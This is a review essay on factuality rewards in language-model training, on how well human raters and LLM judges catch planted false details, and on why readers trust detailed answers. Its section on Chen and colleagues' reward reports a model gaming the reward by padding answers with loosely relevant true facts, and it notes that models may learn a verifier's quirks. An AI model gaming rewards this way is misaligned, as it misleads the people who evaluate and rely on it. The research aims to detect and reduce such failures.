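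Ryu and colleagues highlight a rise in win rate from 10.6% to 68.0%. The 10.6% is for OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new criteria during training. The standard reward scored lower, at 3.1%. It did less damage on science questions, where its win rate was 38.6%, compared with 61.5% for FORK at β = 1.25.

The researchers also tried simpler remedies. Adding two general criteria to each rubric, one for necessity and one for factual correctness, produced a win rate of only 4.3% on medical questions. Giving more weight to existing criteria about what to avoid produced 8.5%. This may be partly because a yes-or-no criterion for a whole answer offers little reward for removing one false sentence if others remain. FORK judges each sentence separately, so every correction can raise the reward.

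The results also depend on how FORK combines precision and recall. A simple average led to slightly higher precision (55.3%) but much lower recall (26.2%), because the model could make up for low recall with high precision. At β = 1.25, recall was 35.8%, the same as with the standard reward, and precision was still 49.0%. None of these experiments rewarded correctness without also rewarding necessity, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from penalising errors and how much from penalising padding.

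### More correct claims and fewer wrong ones

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, first released in August 2025, started from accuracy instead of a rubric. Their reward combines precision, detail and relevance:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that VeriScore finds support for. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The settings λ and μ determine how much detail and relevance count. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering and tested it on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared its answers with the original model's to determine the win rates.

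| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
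| All three, with more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Every version made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones than the original model. With all three parts and a small weight on detail, supported claims rose by 40% and unsupported ones fell by 42%. The main model Chen and colleagues report was trained with the weight on detail set to zero, and it still made 23% more supported claims.

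Some of the improvement in precision came from an earlier stage, in which the model imitated the most accurate of its own sampled answers. This raised precision to 55.9% but reduced the number of supported claims to 17.5. Reinforcement learning with rewards for precision and relevance then raised both precision and the number of supported claims. The precision formula may help explain why detail increased without a separate reward for it. A very short answer can't get a high reward, because one supported claim out of one scores only 0.5 for precision, while ten out of ten score 0.91.

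When the reward did not measure relevance, the model gamed it by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Adding the reward for detail made this worse. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose, but the win rate fell to 36.9%.

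Rewarding precision alone can also encourage very short answers. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this when they used DPO. More accurate answers tended to be shorter, so the model learned to be brief. They therefore used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by about 10% or less.

Too much weight on detail brought back irrelevant facts even when the reward included relevance. The formula shows why. Suppose an answer has 61 claims, of which 44 are supported, about the average for the last row of the table. Without the detail term, another claim raises the expected precision reward only if its chance of being supported is above 71%. With the detail term at λ = 0.1, the threshold drops to 62%. General background facts are easily above either threshold, whether or not the reader needs them. Under a rubric with no penalty for errors, another claim raises the expected reward if it has any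 chance of meeting another criterion.

These results depend on automatic checks. Chen and colleagues used a faster version of VeriScore for training and the original for testing, but no one checked the claims by hand. The model may therefore have learned to fit some of VeriScore's quirks as well as to give better answers.

They also tested two existing reasoning models, whose training had probably focused on mathematics and programming. QwQ 32B made more supported claims per answer than Qwen 2.5 32B, a similar model without that training (27.3 against 21.9), but its precision was lower (38.3% against 51.4%). GPT-4o still preferred QwQ's answers 68.0% of the time.

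## Do graders catch false details?

Human raters and LLM judges both miss many false details. In one recent test, LLM judges given a correct source caught nearly all the errors it covered but missed most of the others. Missed errors matter for training as well as test scores.

Researchers usually test whether graders catch false details by making one detail in a good answer false and seeing whether the grade falls. In an answer about Ilse Marwede, the invented botanist, they might change the year of her guide to mosses from 1907 to 1904 and leave everything else as it was. They then know exactly what is wrong, and any fall in the grade should be due to that change.

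The test also needs harmless edits, such as paraphrases, that should leave the grade alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, report two rates:

S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changes

A judge that gives every answer the same verdict scores S = 1 and R = 0. A judge that changes its verdict after any edit scores S = 0 and R = 1, so it would look perfect on a test that contained only planted errors.

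### People paid to rate answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides errors from raters. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer was factually incorrect. The researchers also checked some of the answers themselves.

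| Tone | Marked factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors most often in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers marked the fewest. The researchers' error figure was about 11 times the crowdworkers' for assertive answers and less than twice for cautious ones. These ratios only roughly indicate how many errors the crowdworkers missed, because the researchers checked fewer answers and acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual statements, so they differed from the assertive ones in detail as well as tone.

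Low pay may explain some of the misses. Workers received £0.60 to check two answers for seven kinds of error. Median pay was just over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Even an error that raters notice may barely affect the grade. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared the marked errors with overall scores from other raters. Factual errors were associated with a much smaller drop in score than refusals to answer were.

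Raters also disagree about what counts as an error. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), workers who had passed a qualification test checked summaries for factual errors. Their agreement on whether a summary contained any was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.19 for errors that distort the source rather than add to it.

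People can fail to recognise an error even when they know where to look. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (Son, Ko and colleagues, 2024), an annotator planted errors in 88 answers, mostly about Korean culture. Three reviewers then judged whether each altered passage was true. The researchers discarded 34 answers because the reviewers could not identify the error.

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues tested people and language models as graders. They added factual errors to some answers and fake references to others. Both people and models overlooked errors and gave credit for fake references, to varying degrees. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model on human preferences can add to the problem by making raters approve more of its wrong answers.

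### LLM judges in 2024

Son and colleagues tested LLM judges on their remaining 54 answers, which are part of a larger collection called KUDGE. All three reviewers had recognised the errors in these answers, so none of the errors was especially obscure, at least to Koreans. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first graded each altered answer without seeing the original, and the researchers read the models' comments to check whether they had found the error.

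| Size of the change | Answers | Found by GPT-4o | Found by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 54 | 9 | 9 |

Many false names, dates and figures amount to a changed word or two, and the judges found almost none of these.

The graders did better when they saw the original and altered answers side by side. GPT-4o preferred the original in 36 of the 54 pairs and Claude in 37, about two thirds, compared with the half expected from guessing. But GPT-4o named the error in only 26 pairs and Claude in 32, and they gave made-up reasons for their choice in 13 and 16 pairs, respectively. This comparison probably overstates how well they catch errors, because graders seldom see two answers that are identical except for one error.

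Two reward models scored the original higher in only 39% and 43% of the pairs. With so few pairs, that isn't clearly worse than chance. But in about 90% of KUDGE's ordinary pairs, both models gave the higher score to the answer that people had rated much higher. A reward model can therefore match people's judgments of general quality and still not help detect a single false detail.

### Judges in 2026

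More recent judges do much better on pairs. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o expanded correct answers on medicine, law, science and other subjects into three to five sentences, then wrote a flawed version of each with a false fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing qualification. Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most measures across all 2,092 pairs.

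Judges differed widely on difficult pairs, which the average does not show. Among 245 pairs that at least one judge had got wrong, the best and worst judges were almost 80 percentage points apart in accuracy on false facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on these pairs, at 89.7%, but its accuracy was only 59.2% when the flawed answer left out a qualification. Selecting pairs by the judges' own mistakes exaggerates their weaknesses, so these figures are better for comparing judges than for estimating how often they fail.

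Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested recent judges on single answers and one specific error, citing a document that a newer one has replaced. They used 48 replaced internet standards. Each wrong answer cited the old standard as current. The researchers matched it with three correct answers:

- one citing the new standard
- one citing the old standard, but for a date before its replacement
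- one citing a different old standard that a newer document had updated without replacing

These controls identify judges that object to anything old. An error counted as caught only if the judge said that the cited document had been replaced.

The judges always saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 old standards as still in force.

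| Judge | All 48 errors, documents only | All 48 errors, correct record | 24 removed from the record, documents only | 24 removed from the record, faulty record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 48 | 23 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 48 | 23 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 48 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 47 | 13 | 0 |

With a correct record, the judges caught almost everything, but so would a simple lookup without a language model. With the faulty record, they missed errors they had caught from the documents alone. Gemini's catches fell from 23 to one, although it still had both documents. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't restore most of the lost catches.

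A warning that the record might be incomplete brought Gemini back to 22 catches, GPT-5.5 to 23 and Claude to 17, but Gemma only to five. It also brought back false alarms about standards that were still in force. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges had mostly gone back to relying on the documents rather than learning to weigh them against the record.

A model can also avoid an error without reporting it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight models acted as judges in a simulated court, where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error and the correct record was available. The error reached 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but the models corrected it in just 9%. When the prompt stated their duty to correct errors, the rate rose to 25%. Claude Opus 5 did much better than the rest, correcting the error in 53% of its rulings without the reminder and 84% with it. Writing a ruling isn't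 the same as grading an answer, but the results suggest that graders should have explicit instructions to list errors.

### Which errors get through

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, compared different kinds of error. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original answers and planted the errors, and graduate students checked that each change deserved a lower grade. GPT-4 Turbo then scored the original and altered answers separately and gave an explanation each time.

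| Planted change | Example | Score did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Essential fact removed | – | 64% |
| Number changed | 1987 to 1887 | 59% |
| New false fact added | – | 56% |
| Name replaced | Poland to London | 51% |
| Fact replaced with a related one | Electricity to magnetism | 51% |
| Fact reversed | "Will" to "won't" | 46% |

The judge did not lower the score for 54% of the 483 factual changes. Wrong numbers went unpenalized more often than reversed facts, but with only 68 to 94 answers of each kind, that difference could be chance. The score also changed after 29% of harmless rewrites, so some of the lower scores after factual changes were probably noise. Sometimes the judge mentioned the error in its explanation and still didn't lower the score.

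Graders can miss small changes of meaning that leave every name and number correct. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims so that they went further than their evidence, for example by changing "this basin" to "all basins". They compared seven judges at settings where harmless edits seldom changed the verdict (S = 94.5%), and only 31.9% of the meaning-changing edits changed it. The judges were about 12 points better at noticing that a claim covered more cases than at noticing that it had become more certain, as when a "may" is deleted.

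Context also affects how easy an error is to recognise. When an old internet standard and its replacement had nearly identical titles, the judges in Shah and colleagues' test caught 29 to 33 of 33 errors from the documents alone. When the titles differed, they caught 2 to 13 of 15. The judges seem to have treated similar titles as evidence that one document had replaced the other.

### What helps

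A reference text makes the biggest difference in these tests. When Doddapaneni and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the original answer as a reference, it gave full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual errors. The 11% isn't directly comparable with the 54%, because a deduction for any reason counted as a catch. The reference was also unusually complete, since it contained the correct version of every altered fact. An ordinary reference answer doesn't mention most of the details that a longer answer might add.

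More grading instructions don't necessarily help. Without a reference, a detailed rubric raised GPT-4 Turbo's miss rate from 54% to 73%. The rubric's 1-to-3 scale left little room for a small deduction, and a 1-to-5 scale worked slightly better. But when the judge compared two answers, adding detailed rules and telling it to look for made-up content reduced misses from 46% to 42%.

The planted-error test by Gharsallah and colleagues showed that grading claim by claim also helps. They took 100 questions people had typed into Google and had a program write five versions of each answer, each with more wrong facts than the last. In one set, the date of the American Declaration of Independence changes to August and then to 1781, and in the last version the colonies escape Spanish rule.

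The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how well each method's scores followed this order. A tau of −1 means that the score always falls as errors increase. Six LLM judges had taus between −0.70 and −0.86, while methods that split the answer into claims and compared them with the reference had taus between −0.94 and −0.96. The open model Llama 3.3 70B had a tau of −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the answers and a smaller program compared the claims. Its knowledge was the same in both cases, so the method seems to account for much of the difference.

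These results are correlations, not detection rates. The LLM judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the experiments date from 2025, although the current version of the paper is from September 2026. Some of the planted errors are easy to spot from the answer alone. For example, the first altered version of the Independence Day answer moves the declaration to 5 August but still says that Congress had voted "two days earlier, on July 2".

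Search can supply facts missing from both the judge and the reference. SAFE, which searches Google for each claim, was usually right when it disagreed with crowd workers. Gharsallah and colleagues also cite FELM, a 2023 test in which GPT-4-based judges were unreliable at finding errors but consistently did better with retrieved documents. The benefit depends on what the search finds, and a judge can readily follow a wrong source, as in the case of the faulty record of internet standards.

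### Correct details that graders reject

A judge can also make the opposite mistake and mark down a correct detail because the reference answer doesn't mention it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examines 26 answers that were labeled wrong based on reference answers but that human annotators judged correct. LLM judges given only the references scored them 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

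Across 624 answers, right-or-wrong grading against references was too strict 66 times and too lenient five times. Most of the overly strict grades involved an incomplete reference. The paper concludes that a grader can trust a match with the reference, but needs independent facts when the reference doesn't settle whether an answer is right.

Some judges mark down almost any departure from the reference. In Doddapaneni and colleagues' test, Llama 3 70B gave full marks to only 1% of answers with factual errors, but also to only 13% of harmless rewrites. GPT-4 Turbo gave full marks to 63% of the harmless rewrites.

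When an answer includes a detail that the reference answer leaves out, a lenient grader may accept the detail even if it is false, and a strict grader may reject it even if it is true. Strict grading may therefore discourage correct details as well as errors, and lenient grading may encourage both.

### Does more detail hide more errors?

None of these studies varies the amount of detail in an answer and measures how often graders miss the same error. Li and colleagues come closest. In some versions of their answer pairs, they add irrelevant text to only the flawed answer, making it about twice as long. This tests whether a judge mistakes length for quality, not whether a false date is harder to find among 80 facts than 20. On the 245 difficult pairs, the best and worst judges were 74 points apart on this test, so length misleads some judges much more than others.

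*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for LLM judges, includes a check that longer and shorter versions of an answer get the same score when their factual content is the same. Gharsallah and colleagues suggest that a long, detailed answer may need more extensive changes before its meaning shifts noticeably, but they didn't test this.

A direct test would be to plant the same false detail in a short answer and in a more detailed version of it, then compare how often graders miss it. Even if the rates were equal, graders would miss more false details in longer answers. Suppose a grader misses each false claim half the time. In the earlier invented example, the short answer had one false claim and the least accurate long answer had eight, so the grader would miss an average of half a claim in the short answer and four in the long one. If the misses are independent, it would also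 have a 99.6% chance of catching at least one of the eight. A grader that only has to say whether an answer contains an error could therefore do better on long answers even while missing more false details in them.

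## Do people trust detailed answers more, and can they spot the errors?

People tend to trust an answer more when it comes with a longer explanation, whether or not the answer is right. In experiments with chatbots, people mostly judge whole answers whose explanations vary in length or are left out. Evidence on precise details comes mainly from older experiments, in which people judged statements by witnesses, forecasters and others.

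### Longer explanations, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Each person judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history or to short trivia questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50–63% of the answers were right.

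One group of 122 participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. The other 179 participants saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. Depending on the model, long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and short ones a median of 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasoning (for example, "I am sure that the answer is [A]").

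Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The Bayes factor was over 100 for short explanations against none and 25 for long against short, meaning the results were that many times more probable if confidence differed than if it didn't. Both are strong evidence that length affects confidence, but they don't measure how large the effect is.

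The extra length didn't help people judge which answers were right. The researchers measured this with the AUC, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasoning. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the results were about four times as probable if length made no difference as if it did.

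Participants did only slightly better with the models' ordinary explanations (AUC 0.59–0.60). The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored much higher (0.75–0.78), so the explanations left out information that was available in the models. When the researchers counted only the cases in which the stated confidence matched the internal probability, people's AUC rose to 0.65–0.69. That gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to suit the same data.

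Most participants had little other information to judge the answers by. On the multiple-choice questions, they also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at judging the model's answers.

This experiment varied how long the explanations were, but not how specific. The long explanation of a collision between two carts, for example, mostly restates the conservation of momentum and adds no names, dates or figures. Participants judged only whether the final answer was right, so the experiment didn't measure how many would notice a false detail in the explanation.

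The models are also old. Trusting longer text is a habit of readers, so it could well persist with newer models. But it does less harm when a model is usually right, because the extra confidence is more often justified.

### Answers with and without explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested explanations and sources separately. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each, they saw a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The response contained the answer alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

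The table gives the share of participants' final answers that were correct. The last column is the average of the two before it.

| Theta's response | Theta right | Theta wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

An explanation raised people's accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. With 308 answers in each cell, the drop alone could be due to chance. The contrast between the two effects is much stronger evidence that explanations made people agree with Theta more, which helped them only when Theta was right.

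The very low scores when Theta was wrong partly reflect the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. Participants who saw the answer alone agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (78.2%) than when it was right (67.2%).

Explanations still raised average accuracy slightly, and would raise it more with a better model. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, their accuracy would have been about 63% with the answer alone and 72% with an explanation. With the explanation, they would also have accepted slightly more of Theta's errors, so explanations can make readers more accurate overall but less likely to catch a given mistake.

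Participants thought the explanations justified wrong answers about as well as right ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the justification at 5.52 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to a correct answer also cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 71.4% to 28.2%.

Participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. For the question about Brazil, one explanation answered "yes" but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it was not. Specific figures can therefore help people spot an error, but participants still accepted most of these answers. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions,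 and the researchers hadn't planted them, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

Sources were the only addition that clearly reduced agreement with wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate.

### Arguments for an answer, and arguments against it

Models now often display their reasoning, which can add pages to an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people who can't solve a problem themselves. High school graduates each judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the eight answers were correct, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

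Palod and colleagues compared five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw either the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | False trust |
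|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that they increase false trust. Their figures support only part of this. By their measure, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, which the researchers attribute to those participants' limited knowledge. The full reasoning led people to accept many more correct answers and about the same number of wrong ones, so it seems to have informed them.

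The results for the one-sided argument fit their conclusion better, since people who saw it accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a four-point difference is about four judgements. Even the seven-point advantage of seeing both sides could be due to chance.

The comparison between the full reasoning and its summary comes closest to a test of length, although a summary also differs from the original in style and content. People accepted more answers when they saw the full reasoning, and most of the increase came from correct answers. This result is less discouraging than that of Steyvers and colleagues.

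Participants judged answers less accurately when they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. In those cases, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Reasoning that seemed unhelpful may often have been poor reasoning that ended in a wrong answer.

### Errors that people notice in everyday use

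Laboratory participants can't look things up, and most have no stake in the answer. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, instead surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their own use of ChatGPT. Of those who used large language models, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% said they had come across one. More than half of those who had come across one recognised it by the poor quality of the content, such as an inconsistent or plainly wrong answer.

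People can report only the errors they noticed, and surveys miss the rest. A wrong birth date in a well-written biography is neither inconsistent nor absurd, so a reader would have to know the right date or look it up to catch the error. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked what AI systems told them. One participant in their own study had never noticed a hallucination but added, "I can't rule out being affected".

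Noticing errors doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Almost half (49%) said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 31% described a significant loss of trust. Some based their trust on what was at stake. One participant trusted the information completely when errors were acceptable, and about 70–80% when it had to be correct.

People evaluating answers also go by appearances. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), participants chose the more trustworthy of several responses, and their choices didn't always match the responses' objective quality. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators assessed several models in three rounds. They relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and well-written wrong answers then passed as credible. The detail may have tired them, but the researchers changed both the tasks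 and the assessment forms between rounds, so they can't attribute the greater reliance on surface features to density alone.

These results agree with those from paid raters, who marked the fewest errors in the most assertive answers. None of them isolates the effect of a precise detail. The relevant experiments on this effect are older and concern human speakers.

### Details that fit the story

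Adding a detail to a statement can make it seem more probable, although it can never make it more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a fictional, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. The great majority ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Both experts and lay people made such mistakes.

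The detail about feminism is persuasive because it fits Linda's character. When 88 students ranked the same statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each group, 85% put "active in the feminist movement" above "feminist bank teller", and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by this resemblance. If so, a detail unrelated to her character, such as the colour of her front door, should not have the same effect.

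False details in AI answers usually fit the rest of the answer. If a model credits Ilse Marwede, the botanist from the earlier examples, with a guide to mosses that doesn't exist, the book suits the rest of her biography and may make the whole account more convincing.

A specific case can also be easier to call to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the true count for the second group's question can't be smaller.

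Critics object that participants may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. In a different test, one group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and a separate group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The longer prediction received higher estimates. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the first group could not have read the shorter prediction as "suspension but no invasion", because they never saw the alternative. This test is also closer to the situation of someone reading a chatbot's answer, who normally sees only one version.

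People can avoid the mistake when they think about how many people fit a description. Among Stanford students, 68% said that weighing between 124 and 125 pounds was more typical of a woman at the university than weighing more than 135 pounds. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked a different group which women were more numerous, 78% correctly chose those over 135 pounds. The fallacy about people like Linda also becomes much rarer when people are asked how many out of a hundred fit each description. So a precise claim can seem typical without seeming common, and how much it misleads readers depends partly on whether they ask themselves how typical it is or how common.

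### Trivial details in testimony

Jurors usually can't check what a witness saw, so they have to judge how credible the witness is. Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, gave participants summaries of court cases with conflicting witnesses. In a robbery and murder case, how much detail the prosecution witness gave affected judgements of the witness's credibility and the defendant's guilt. Some participants said that a witness who gave more detail must have a better memory of the offender.

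A year later, Bell and Loftus tested details that had no bearing on the crime, as Bell describes in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* A defence witness said that the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". In the version of the trial where the prosecution witness admitted that she couldn't remember the items, 47% of participants convicted the defendant after the vague defence testimony and 6% after the detailed testimony. In another version, nobody asked her about the items, and the extra detail had no statistically significant effect.

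So the detail mattered when it made one witness's memory look better than the other's. In *Effects of detail in eyewitness testimony on decisions by mock jurors*, Heath, Grannemann and colleagues also used two conflicting witnesses, with 283 participants. A witness who gave details made a better impression if the opposing witness gave none. But Bell reports four studies from 1994 in which minor details had no significant effect on judgements of honesty.

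Trivial detail can mislead even as a guide to how well a witness remembers the culprit. Bell cites a 1981 study in which witnesses who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than other witnesses. A witness who notices details like the can of Diet Pepsi may pay less attention to the culprit's face.

Most chatbot users see only one answer, like a juror who hears a single witness, and these experiments offer the least evidence that detail has an effect in that situation. The raters whose choices train chatbots, however, compare two answers to the same question. If one answer gives Marwede's exact birthday and the other gives only the century of her birth, a rater may conclude that the first model has more information about her and prefer the rest of its answer too.

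### Preferring a precise answer that is wrong

People sometimes prefer a precise estimate even when they know it is wrong. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) told participants that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, "140–150" or "50–300". About 90% preferred "140–150", although only "50–300" contains the right number.

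That choice is more sensible than it sounds. The middle of the narrow range is 145, which is off by 14. The middle of the wide range is 175, which is off by 16. Someone who needed a number would do slightly better with the narrow estimate, and would have learned something from it, whereas "50–300" is nearly useless. Yaniv and Foster conclude that people trade accuracy against informativeness. In their model of this trade-off, the measure of inaccuracy is

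error ratio = |true value − middle of the range| / width of the range

which is 1.4 for "140–150" and about 0.06 for "50–300". The ratio is high when a speaker claims more precision than the guess deserves. "120–140" and "130–132" are about equally far from 159, but their ratios are roughly 1.5 and 14, so a listener who learns the truth may well think worse of the second.

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, point out that a speaker immediately gets credit for being informative, but gets credit for being accurate only later, when someone finds out the correct answer. For many of the questions people ask chatbots, nobody ever finds out the correct answer.

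A more precise answer also suggests more confidence. Someone who dates an event to "the 1920s" implies a smaller likely error than someone who dates it to "the twentieth century". To test whether such signals are reliable, Yaniv and Foster had 44 students answer 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges as wide or narrow as they chose. Narrower ranges tended to have smaller errors (the correlation within each student's answers averaged 0.82). In 80% of cases, the midpoint of the range was within about one and a half range-widths of the truth.

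The ranges were much less reliable as statements of fact. Only 55% contained the right answer, or 46% excluding cases in which a student marked the whole scale. When the researchers asked another group for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the right answer, only 43% of those ranges did. Someone who hears "the 1920s" should therefore expect the event to be near that decade, but not necessarily in it.

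People who know little about a question also often give answers more precise than their own confidence justifies. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found this when they let participants choose how precise to be. Participants apparently did this because a vaguer answer would have told the listener too little. Allowing them to answer "don't know" let them avoid it.

### When detail costs the speaker nothing

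Detail can be a good guide to whether a person is lying. In nine studies published in 2023, Verschuere and colleagues asked people to judge whether written statements and interviews were honest. Participants did no better than chance when they could use any cue, but did consistently better when told to rely only on how detailed a statement was.

The likely reason is that detail is harder for a liar to produce than for an honest witness, who can describe what happened from memory. A liar has to make up each detail, keep it consistent with the others, remember it under questioning and risk that someone will check it, so liars tend to stay vague. A language model can produce a false date as easily as a true one, so detail in its answers should no longer be a useful sign that they are true.

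Bayes' rule makes the argument exact. In odds form,

odds that a detailed statement is true = odds that any statement is true × P(detail given true) / P(detail given false)

Suppose that half of all statements are true, and that people give exact details in 60% of true statements and 20% of false ones. A detailed statement is then three times as likely to be true as false, so 75% of detailed statements are true. If a model gives exact details 90% of the time whether or not its statement is true, only 50% of its detailed statements are true, and the detail doesn't help the reader tell which ones. A reader who still applies the human figures will think each of them has a 75% chance of being true.

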